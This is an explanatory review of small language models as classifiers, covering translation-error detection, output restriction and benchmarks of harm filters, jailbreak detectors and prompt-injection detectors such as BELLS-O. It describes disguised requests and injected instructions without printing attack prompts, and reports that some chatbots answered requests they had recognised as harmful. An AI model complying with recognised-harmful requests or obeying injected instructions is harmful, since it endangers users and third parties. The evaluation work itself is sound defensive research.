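To check a translation, a model has to compare two sentences, not just recognise a topic. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Can You Go?*, gave five models English sentences with German translations. Each model had to answer ERR if the translation had a critical error, such as an omission, a wrong name or number, or a lost negation, and NOT if it kept the meaning.

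Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every label is right and around 0 for guessing, and a classifier can't raise it by always choosing the more common label. The formula multiplies the two kinds of correct answer, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of four totals. For the phone that caught 8 of 10 scams and wrongly flagged 9 of 90 harmless messages, it gives:

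MCC = (8 × 81 − 9 × 2) / √(17 × 83 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.56

The table shows the MCC on SynCED-EnDe, a set of 1,000 sentence pairs, half of which contain errors. The researchers published scores after training for only two of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Prompt only | Prompt with 12 examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 | 350 million | −0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| Qwen3 | 600 million | 0.17 | 0.30 | – |
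| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Without training, the 600-million-parameter Qwen did about as well as Gemma and better than Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. Training nearly quadrupled Gemma's score. Chopra and colleagues conclude that quality levels off at around 1 billion parameters, but two trained models are too few to show this, and the larger one did better. They also conclude that models well below 1 billion parameters are good enough, although none of those models scored above 0.30 on this set.

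The scores were much lower on two older sets from a yearly translation competition. The trained Gemma model scored 0.38 on the 2021 set and 0.28 on the 2022 set, while the trained Qwen model scored 0.39 and 0.42. Errors are rarer in these sets (30 and 5.5 percent of the pairs), which makes a high MCC harder to reach. SynCED-EnDe is also partly synthetic, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those a translation system makes. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. Gemma can't have an F1 of 0.98 on errors and 0.81 on good translations when the two are equally common, so even the MCC values may not be fully reliable.

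The models' remaining mistakes on SynCED-EnDe varied with model size. The two models under 1 billion parameters mostly missed wrong numbers and names. Gemma and Llama caught more of these but still had trouble with paraphrases that affected safety and with subtle reversals of sentiment, as when "not a bad result" becomes "a bad result" in German. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen performed most evenly across the error categories.

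Noticing that "15 mg" has become "50 mg" only requires comparing the two sentences, with no medical knowledge, though Chopra and colleagues attribute the missed numbers and names to a weak grasp of facts. For digits, a few lines of ordinary code can make the comparison more reliably. Code wouldn't help with the reversed sentiment, which resembles the problems that even large models have with negation.

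Speed may determine which model a developer can use. On a MacBook Pro, Gemma took about a quarter of a second per sentence, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen took 2.4 seconds.

### No label or the wrong label

A prompted model can fail because it misjudges the text or because the software can't use what it writes. Most accuracy figures combine the two, but Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*. They tested 26 models on 228 records of the kind that sensors and city services send. Each model had at most 4 billion parameters and was rounded to 4 bits. The model had to match each record to a standard template, or data model, such as WeatherObserved. The prompt listed 228 templates under 20 subjects, and the answer had to give a subject and a template in JSON, a format that puts named fields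 in curly brackets.

The list did not include the right subject for 30 records, so no model could answer them correctly. The last two columns of the table exclude these records.

| Model | No usable answer | Usable but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0 | 10 | 188 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0 | 28 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 103 | 95 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning off | 95 | 23 | 97 |
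| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning on | 100 | 21 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 195 | 3 |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 190 | 27 | 2 |

Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B got almost the same number right, but they need different fixes. With reasoning off, 97 of Qwen3's 120 usable answers were correct, so repairing its unusable answers could help a lot. Qwen2.5 always gave a usable answer, but about half of its answers were wrong.

The largest model doesn't always have the fewest failures. Phi-3.5 produced no usable answer for 83 percent of the records. Martella and colleagues attribute its near-zero score to this rather than to a lack of understanding, but only 2 of its 29 usable answers were correct, so a lack of understanding probably contributed too.

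Gemma 3 1B gave valid JSON every time, but mostly the same answer, WasteContainer under WasteManagement. It may have copied this from the prompt, which used that pair as its example of a valid answer, though the paper describes the repetition as a bias of the model. When the researchers asked for a template name without giving a list, Gemma was right on 8 of 10 records. Ten records are far too few for a reliable figure, but the result suggests that the long list or the example caused at least some of the errors.

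The models built to write out their reasoning failed to give a usable answer 32.5 percent of the time on average. Martella and colleagues attribute this to reasoning text appearing in the JSON fields. A model trained to reason before answering may start its reasoning in the field meant for a template name. The models may also have run short of space, because the instructions, list, record, reasoning and answer all had to fit into 2,048 tokens. If the reasoning used up the remaining tokens, the JSON would be cut off before its closing bracket.

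Neither explanation is complete. Turning reasoning off reduced Qwen3 1.7B's failures only from 100 to 95, and Qwen3 0.6B had no failures with reasoning on or off. With just three models in this group, the average is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

The task may not have required much understanding of the records. The researchers also tried TF-IDF, a method that compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It found the right template name 81.6 percent of the time, about as often as the best language models, and took 0.12 milliseconds per record, compared with 312 for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. It did well because many records contain the template's name almost word for word. A small encoder that compares texts by meaning found the right name only 43.4 percent of the time. A language model would be more useful for records whose makers chose their own field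 names, but this test contains too few such records to show how well it would do.

### Restricting the output to permitted labels

App developers have run into the same formatting problem on phones. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of adding Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 0.6B to an Android word-guessing game. At first, a model had to choose a word and return it as JSON with a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. Most early answers wrapped the JSON in Markdown code fences, and about 20 to 30 percent still did after the prompt forbade it. The models also translated the field names, returning "palabra" or "dicas" where the app expected "word" or "hints".

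Oliveira wrote software that tried five repairs in turn. It removed damaged characters and code marks, tried to read the JSON, searched the surrounding text for anything that looked like JSON, and finally ignored the field names and guessed each field from its contents. With Qwen3 0.6B, about 15 to 20 percent of the successful readings needed that last step. A classifier that returns its label as free text can fail in the same ways, though these observations come from one developer, whose model was writing hints rather than classifying.

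Asking the model for fewer fields also helped. If each field is right 85 percent of the time and errors are independent, all seven fields are right in 0.85⁷, or 32 percent, of answers, while two fields are both right in 72 percent. The final version of the app took its words from a fixed list and had the model write only three hints, with stock hints as a fallback. The equivalent for a classifier is to ask the model only for the label and let ordinary code add everything else.

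Restricting the output removes the problem at its source. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a permitted label and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Suppose a shop allows the labels "refund", "delivery" and "complaint", and the model gives these probabilities for its first token:

| First token | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
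|---|---|---|
| "The" | 60% | 0% |
| "refund" | 25% | 62.5% |
| "delivery" | 10% | 25% |
| "complaint" | 5% | 12.5% |

Without the restriction, the model would probably begin a sentence such as "The customer wants her money back." The restriction makes "refund" the most likely answer and ensures that the app can always read the result. Oliveira expects that a similar restriction in the software that runs the model, tied to the exact fields an app needs, would eliminate the format failures.

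The restriction has to cover the labels themselves. Martella and colleagues had turned on a general JSON mode, which favours valid JSON but doesn't limit the output to the fields and template names the app accepts. Phi-3.5 once misspelled a field as "datamodellename", so the app couldn't use the output even though it was valid JSON. If a model reasons first, the software can restrict only the final label. A trained classification layer doesn't need this restriction because it can output only the permitted labels.

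A restricted model can still choose the wrong label, and the error becomes harder to notice. If a customer asks about opening hours, the shop's model can only output "refund", "delivery" or "complaint", so the developer should add a label for everything else. The restriction also wouldn't catch Gemma's constant answer of WasteContainer, because that is an allowed label.

### Trained small models and prompted large ones

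The large models that Li and colleagues tested are now old, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares small models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models labelled the relation between two people or things in a text, such as employer and employee. Trained models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rivalled the two commercial models, which were given only a prompt without examples. One of the small models took about 16 hours to train on a GPU. It nearly tied with the best general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model, and the paper doesn't claim that the two would rank in the same order if the training were repeated with different random settings.

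*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) similarly finds that trained BERT-family encoders match and often beat prompted large models, while being 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster.

The advantage of trained encoders depends on the categories. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), they beat most prompted large models at identifying topic and genre, but most of those models did as well or better on sentiment. The paper's explanation is that the topic and genre labels follow specific written guidelines, which a model can learn from labelled examples. Positive and negative mean much the same everywhere, so a large model has already learned the distinction. A company's own categories are usually more like the genre labels.

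These comparisons give the small model hundreds or thousands of labelled texts and the large one a short prompt. They can help a developer choose between the two, but they don't show that the small model understands text better. Without labelled texts for the task, small encoders lose most of their advantage. *BTZSC* (2026) tests models under this condition on 22 sets of texts. Ordinary BERT-large and ModernBERT-large averaged 35 and 36 percent, while versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another averaged 58 and 60 percent. Such a model can sort messages into new categories by judging whether each message implies a statement such as "This customer wants a refund."

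### Encoders and decoders of equal size

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares the two designs directly using the Ettin models, which come in pairs of one encoder and one decoder and range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair are trained on the same text with the same recipe, except that the encoder learns to fill in hidden words and the decoder learns to predict the next word.

The encoders were better at classification and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, the sentence-pair task on which BERT learned its word-overlap shortcut, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder. Decoders given further training on the encoder's objective still did worse than models trained as encoders from the start. So for classification alone, an encoder can be less than half the size of a decoder.

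ModernBERT's failure on the insurance emails shows the limits of this advice. ModernBERT was trained mainly on English, while the Llama models were trained on more of the languages in the threads. For a message in Luxembourgish, a model's training text may matter more than whether it is an encoder or a decoder. A phone may also already have a decoder in memory for other features, and a separate encoder would take up more.

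### Conditions for good results

The successful classifiers had only two labels for the emails and translations, three for the laws and eleven for the papers. Ordinary BERT-large scored only 2 or 3 percent on four of the sets in *BTZSC*, probably because they had dozens of labels, and the best encoder with sentence-pair training reached only 14 to 38 percent on those sets. The labels also have to stay the same for a while, since any change means relabelling and retraining.

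Most of the texts were short. The academic papers averaged more than 10,000 words, but the models read at most 4,096 tokens of each, and a paper's subject is usually clear from the first few pages. A complaint that only becomes clear in the last email of a long thread would be harder to classify.

The best results came from models trained for the task and tested on texts from the same sources as their training data. None of these studies trained a classifier at one company and tested it at another, or tested it on messages from a year later. A developer can at least train on older messages and test on the most recent ones to see whether accuracy is already falling as customers, products and wording change.

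The accuracy a classifier needs depends on how much harm its errors do. At 96 percent accuracy, the insurer's model mislabels 40 of every 1,000 emails, and most of those clients will wait a little longer for a reply. The same error rate could be dangerous in a translated medicine leaflet. In content moderation, the error rate could also rise quickly, because people change their wording to get past the filter, which an insurer's clients have no reason to do.

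## Harm filters: explicit content, disguised requests and harmless lookalikes

A harm filter (also called a guard model, guardrail or supervisor) labels requests to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, as harmful or harmless. On openly harmful requests, the best small filters perform almost as well as much larger models. Disguised requests are harder to classify, and the detectors built to catch them also flag many harmless requests that have the same form.

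### What a harm filter learns and what it returns

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests without a filter, but they sometimes answer requests they can recognise as harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had models classify requests and, separately, answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 percent of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate filter can stop such requests before the chatbot responds.

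Developers train a filter on requests and answers that people or larger models have labelled under a set of rules. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHILLGuard* for a Chinese filter whose rules have 31 categories. They collected about 480,000 texts from social media and had a language model turn some of them into requests. They also had real users' prompts rewritten to make their purpose less explicit. Four large models then voted on whether each request was safe, and a fifth settled ties. The finished training set has 405,007 examples. A filter trained on it learns the rules as those five models applied them, including their mistakes.

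Many recent filters are language models that write their label as text, sometimes followed by the type of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The app's developer has to decide how to handle content labeled controversial.

Some products detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, often by disguising a request. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, is a jailbreak detector. It may let an openly harmful question through because the question is not disguised.

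### How BELLS-O compares 33 systems

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were specialised filters and detectors, and the rest were general language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a short prompt to answer 1 if the text was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The researchers measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, time per verdict and cost. None of the three researchers sells filters, but one of the few earlier comparisons came from a vendor that put its own products at the top of most categories.

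| Test | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly worded requests | 1,100 | 300 | 24 |
| Chatbot answers | 1,000 | 300 | 23 |
| Disguised requests (four sets) | 17,104 | 1,945 | 19 |
| Instructions planted to take over a model (two sets) | 462 | 1,766 | 19 |

The openly worded requests cover 11 types of harm, with 100 for each type. The researchers wrote some, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request, and the team left out borderline cases.

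An early run showed how easily a surface cue can get into such a test. A small model from the company Mistral scored about 97 percent, far ahead of the others, but the researchers noticed that another Mistral model had generated some of the requests. Every generated request was harmful, so writing style alone revealed the label. After a different model paraphrased the 380 generated requests, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, and no other system's score changed much.

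The prompt also affects a general model's accuracy. A longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on openly worded requests from 74.5 to 84.5 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9 to 86.1. Waibl and colleagues used the short prompt for every model, so their results understate the accuracy Claude can reach.

### Openly harmful requests

The table shows seven of the systems, with rates in percent.

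| System | Parameters | Detection, requests | False positives, requests | Detection, answers | False positives, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss (general) | 120 billion | 93.5 | 0.3 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
| Ministral (general) | 3 billion | 92.9 | 1.7 | 96.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 92.7 | 0.7 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | not public | 89.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
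| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |

Ministral, a general model small enough for a phone, detected nearly as many harmful requests as the leading filter, and the difference was not statistically significant. It raised more false alarms, especially on answers, where it flagged about 21 of the 300 harmless ones. The smallest Qwen3Guard also came close to the leading filter, with a thirteenth as many parameters. It trailed by 3 points or less on ten of the 11 types of harm, but it caught only 80 percent of requests about self-harm, compared with 91 percent for the larger version. Chance could explain part of that gap, since there were only 100 requests of each type. The gap was 3 points on answers about self-harm.

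These results don't show that the filters classify requests by meaning. The test includes no harmless requests that sound alarming, such as the question about killing a process on a computer, so a filter that relied on alarming words could score well. The scores by type of harm give some reason to suspect that the filters do rely on such words. Across all 24 systems, average detection was about 90 percent for weapons of mass destruction and 74 percent for manipulation, which people can ask about without using obviously dangerous words.

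Qwen3Guard's results depend more on how a developer treats its middle label, "controversial", than on the model's size. The figures in the table are for the strict setting, which counts that label as harmful. In the loose setting, which counts it as harmless, the 0.6-billion-parameter version detected 80.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 92.7, and 87.2 percent of harmful answers, down from 92.8. The 8-billion-parameter version's detection of harmful requests fell by about as much, to 82.3 percent. The strict setting looks clearly better on this test, but the test has no borderline harmless requests, so it can't measure how often the strict setting wrongly flags them, which is its main drawback.

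A similar choice may explain why two studies of ShieldGemma, a Google filter, contradict each other. Waibl and colleagues found that it flagged no harmless requests but missed four-fifths of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters and found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too much. The studies used different test texts, but such a large difference in results suggests that the two teams also turned the model's output into a label in different ways.

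None of these systems ran on a phone. The general models, including Ministral, ran on their providers' or hosting companies' servers, and most of the specialised filters ran on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Handling one request at a time on the H100, both versions of Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, so the smaller one was no faster. On a phone, it would probably be much faster than the larger one. The model might also have to be stored at 4 bits per parameter to run on a phone, which made the smart-home models choose the wrong device more often.

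### Disguised requests and the harmless requests that resemble them

A disguise can change how a request is written, how the writer frames it or what text surrounds it. To build their own set of disguised requests, Waibl and colleagues applied the same nine groups of disguise methods to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmless requests remain harmless when disguised, and the researchers labelled them that way. The set therefore works much like a collection of contrast pairs, and a system that judges only by form should flag harmless and harmful requests at about the same rate.

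The first two columns of figures below are averages over several sets of disguised requests, and the last two show how often each system flagged requests in the researchers' own set. All rates are percentages. The letter I marks a specialised detector, and G marks a general model.

| System | Type | Detection, average | False positives, average | Harmful requests flagged, own set | Harmless requests flagged, own set |
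|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | G | 90.5 | 15.9 | 84.4 | 7.8 |
| Ministral 14B | G | 68.3 | 9.7 | 66.5 | 13.1 |
| Ministral 3B | G | 74.4 | 29.3 | about 75 | 40.7 |
| Lakera Guard | I | 95.3 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 53.6 |
| PIGuard | I | 72.7 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 52.3 |
| LLM Guard | I | about 63 | about 50 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | I | about 52 | about 31 | about 18 | 12.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | I | about 44 | about 26 | about 14 | 11.8 |

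The median false-positive rate was 50.4 percent for the specialised detectors and 14.2 percent for the general models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to a request's form rather than its intent. The last two columns are better evidence for this than the medians. PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, while GPT-5.2 flagged harmful ones about eleven times as often. The 22-million-parameter detector flagged 70.5 percent of the harmful requests and 70.0 percent of the harmless ones in the group of disguises it caught most often.

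This is the shortcut learning that made BERT rely on word overlap, though here the developers partly intended it, because a jailbreak detector is supposed to detect disguises. A detector that flags a disguised but harmless question is arguably working as designed, and the flag counts as a false positive only because the researchers labeled requests by intent. Labeling by intent makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether a request is dangerous, but it tests Prompt Guard 2 on a task its developers didn't design it for.

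But the two small detectors also missed most of the disguised requests in the researchers' own set. They caught fewer than one in five overall and none in two of the nine groups. Both caught about nine in ten in a public collection of real attempts. They may have learned the particular forms of disguise in their training examples, which the public collection, dating from 2024, may closely resemble.

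The median of 50.4 percent needs careful interpretation. It comes from only five specialised detectors, so it is the rate of the middle one, LLM Guard. In one of the sets, all 836 harmless prompts are versions of a single sentence. The rate also applies to harmless requests in disguise, which few people write, so it is a poor guide to everyday messages, where the same detectors can be far more accurate.

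In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for a model in text it will read, such as a web page or an email. PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of the injections tested, with a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent. No general model caught more than 69.2 percent, perhaps because they were asked about harm and many injected instructions aren't harmful in themselves. The 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58 percent and flagged almost none of the harmless texts. It averaged 93.5 percent on one set and 22.8 percent on the other, so here too it seems to recognise some forms and not others.

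General models also have gaps. In eight of the nine groups of disguises, the median general model caught at least 80 percent of harmful requests, but in the ninth it caught 10 percent. Only two of the 19 systems caught more than half of the harmful requests in that group, and both also flagged most of the harmless ones.

### What larger models do better

Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models in a family rarely detected more disguised requests, but mostly raised fewer false alarms. Detection and false-positive rates can fall together simply because a model flags less overall, so it helps to subtract the false-positive rate from the detection rate, which gives zero for a system that flags at random.

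| Change of model | Detection | False positives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B to 14B | 74.4 to 68.3 | 29.3 to 9.7 | 45 to 59 |
| gpt-oss 20B to 120B | 67.3 to 88.2 | about 9 to 14.7 | 58 to 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 76.6 to 77.7 | 25.6 to 14.4 | 51 to 63 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 90.5 to 86.4 | 15.9 to 12.5 | 75 to 74 |

By this measure, GPT-5.4 flags fewer requests than GPT-5.2 but is no better at separating harmful from harmless ones. In the two comparisons where only model size changes, Ministral and gpt-oss, the larger model separates them better, in one case because it raises fewer false alarms and in the other because it detects more harmful requests. The gpt-oss result is uncertain because the smaller model gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts. There is therefore little evidence for a general rule about size and false alarms.

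The Ministral result is the most relevant for phones. The 3-billion-parameter version did nearly as well as the leading filter on openly harmful requests, but it flagged 41 percent of the harmless requests in the researchers' own disguised set. The 14-billion-parameter version flagged 13 percent but is too large for most phones.

### The "bitter lesson" a year later

In 2025 Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised harm filters and six general models on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones, and combined the results into a single score. All six general models ranked above all five specialised systems. GPT-4 came first with 0.926 out of 1. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and it was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The researchers argued that the "bitter lesson" of AI research applied to harm filters. This is the observation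 that general methods which use more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

Some of the specialised systems missed nearly everything that wasn't disguised. LLM Guard caught no harmful requests at all in nine of 11 categories, and Prompt Guard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, never caught more than 20 percent in any category. Both did much better on disguised requests, with about 80 and 55 percent. (The paper's main table appears to have the columns for plain and disguised requests the wrong way round, judging by its figures for each category.)

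Mariaccia also worked on BELLS-O, which reaches a different conclusion about openly harmful requests, partly because it included better filters. The 2025 comparison left out IBM's Granite Guardian, which caught 93.1 percent of openly harmful requests in 2026, and Qwen3Guard wasn't available yet. Llama Guard 4, which appears in both studies, did poorly in both, averaging about 63 percent in 2025 and 70 percent in 2026.

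The method changed too. The 2025 score penalised jailbreak detectors for missing openly harmful requests, while Waibl and colleagues tested most specialised systems only on the task they were designed for. This is fairer, but a developer who installs only a jailbreak detector would still miss openly harmful requests, as the earlier study found.

The lesson has mostly held for disguised requests. In the 2026 study, only general models combined a high detection rate with a tolerable number of false alarms. Many were slow, however, and the median general model took 37 times as long on these requests as the median specialised detector.

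### Does a harm filter need to be large?

Several results suggest that a harm filter doesn't need a large model. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared a 300-million-parameter model with Mistral-7B before choosing one for a filter. The small model had a higher F1 on both test sets, 79 against 74 on WildGuard and 23 against 21 on ToxicChat. Both models did poorly on ToxicChat, so their similar scores there mean little.

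Better training data then helped far more than the larger model had. Ilin and colleagues removed examples that the model kept getting wrong, because they assumed many were mislabeled. The small model scored 69 on ToxicChat after training on a cleaned mixture of three collections, including ToxicChat's own training examples. Mistral-7B didn't get the same training, so the study can't show whether it would have improved as much.

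*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well filters detect familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar formats. Most filters are trained on single requests and answers, but an app may also need to check a record of an AI agent's actions or judge a conversation by a company's own rules. The table shows F1 on one test of agent records and two tests with custom rules.

| System | Agent records | Custom rules, first test | Custom rules, second test |
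|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard 0.6B is the smallest Qwen3Guard after further training. Pham and colleagues wrote each of 1,000 cases in several formats, such as a request, a conversation and an agent record. Training moved the model's vectors for versions of the same case closer together, so that format would affect the label less. Without that step, average F1 was about 20 points lower. The researchers also trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions and describe the gains as small but consistent. The original 4-billion-parameter filter had failed on agent records just as badly as the 0.6-billion one, so a larger model would not have solved the problem without the new training.

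UniGuard may be less reliable than its scores suggest. The main results don't include false-positive rates, and a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 67 if half the test cases are harmful. The training data is also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the filter can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

Wu and colleagues' results support both sides. They compared small and large versions of five filter families on prompts, on the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and on the final answers. The table shows the F1 of each version.

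| Filter family | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 billion | 48.4 and 73.1 | 52.9 and 63.1 | 51.0 and 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 billion | 49.4 and 60.5 | 53.9 and 59.0 | 50.4 and 57.9 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 billion | 83.5 and 91.2 | 65.9 and 82.6 | 68.7 and 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 85.5 and 88.4 | 71.8 and 75.7 | 81.5 and 83.6 |
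| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 88.2 and 88.3 | 76.6 and 84.3 | 81.7 and 86.1 |

The larger version always scored higher, but the gap on prompts ranged from 25 points for Llama Guard 3 to almost nothing for YuFeng-XGuard. Model family mattered more than size, as YuFeng-XGuard with 0.6 billion parameters beat Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion on all three kinds of text. The larger Llama Guard 3 only just reached an F1 of about 73 on prompts, the score that flagging every prompt would give.

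In the three families whose small versions did well on prompts, the larger version had a greater advantage on reasoning texts than on prompts. A reasoning text can be several thousand tokens long and may discuss a harmful act only to reject it, so the filter has to process more text and connect more of its parts. The prompts may also have been too easy to classify. The harmful ones came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from real conversations, so a filter could partly separate them by style. Style is less useful for the reasoning texts because they all came from the same four models.

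A filter can label a text correctly for the wrong reason. Of the 18 filters, only the two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard and two larger filters, Octopus and GPTSafeGuard, explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the passages that larger models and human annotators had marked as evidence. The overlap was low for all four, at most 15 out of 100, though some of this may be because the scoring counts shared words and so penalises an explanation that paraphrases the text. The two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard differed by less than 2 points. Greater size also didn't protect against every disguise. One type lowered the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard on final answers from 86 to 35.

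The rules a filter is trained on may matter more than any of this. Yu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, on 51,745 Chinese examples labelled under their own 31 categories. Its F1 was about 77, while their own filter of the same size scored 89.8. Their filter had an advantage because its training data came from the same sources as the test examples, but a developer with unusual rules would also want to train on matching data. A company that wants to block investment advice, for example, can't expect a filter trained on violence and hate speech to do it, whatever the filter's size.

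## Confidence, rare targets and passing cases to a larger model

Researchers usually test filters on collections in which a large share of the texts are harmful. On a phone, scams and other harmful messages are rare, so a much larger share of a filter's warnings are false. When the model's confidence is low, a developer can withhold its label or pass the message to a larger model. Both methods depend on the small model having low confidence when it is wrong.

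### One scam in a thousand messages

Suppose people receive 100,000 messages, 100 of them scams, and a classifier detects 95 percent of the scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 warnings, 95 are correct, a precision of about 9 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of scams and harmless messages, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 percent.

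The calculation is simpler with odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a message is a scam are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag changes them as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The ratio here is 95, so the odds that a warning is right are 95 to 999, a precision of about 9 percent. Catching all 100 scams would barely change that, but halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 16 percent. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent.

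Most tests are too small to measure such a low rate. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in BELLS-O, but a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none out of 300.

### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 messages, each with 80 percent confidence, about 800 of the labels are correct.

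The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to calculate it. Researchers sort the labels into bands by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent. In each band they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more messages:

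ECE = sum over bands of (share of messages in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model labels 800 messages with an average confidence of 98 percent and gets 90 percent of them right. It labels another 200 with an average confidence of 70 percent and gets 65 percent right. The gaps are 8 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.4 points.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. A model that labels all 100,000 messages harmless with 99.9 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it catches no scams.

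Calibration also depends on how common the target is. A classifier that gives its flags 99 percent confidence could be well calibrated on the balanced test set, but on the phone only 9 percent of those flags would be right. If the developer knows how rare scams are, the odds formula can correct the confidence, but usually the developer knows the rate only roughly, and it changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that calibration generally gets worse faster than accuracy when the data changes, though it supports this with a worked example, not a measurement.

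### How well calibrated harm filters are

Liu and colleagues tested nine harm filters on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 points on requests and 11.4 on chatbot answers, and they consider anything above 10 poor. Most of the filters were overconfident, giving most of their labels a confidence of 90 to 100 percent. Calibration was worse on disguised requests. WildGuard, which had the lowest average ECE on requests, had an F1 of 92.8 on a set of disguised requests, but its ECE there was 34.9 points. A filter can therefore label most requests correctly and still give unreliable confidence scores.

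Most of those filters had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) included smaller ones. The table shows each filter's average ECE, in points, over seven collections, and the percentage of harmless lookalikes, such as questions about how to kill a mosquito, that it correctly let through.

| Filter | Parameters | Average ECE | Harmless lookalikes let through |
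|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 16.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 14.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 13.8 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 billion | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| Granite Guardian | 5 billion | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 19.8 | 97.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 11.9 | 89.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 16.1 | 98.0 |

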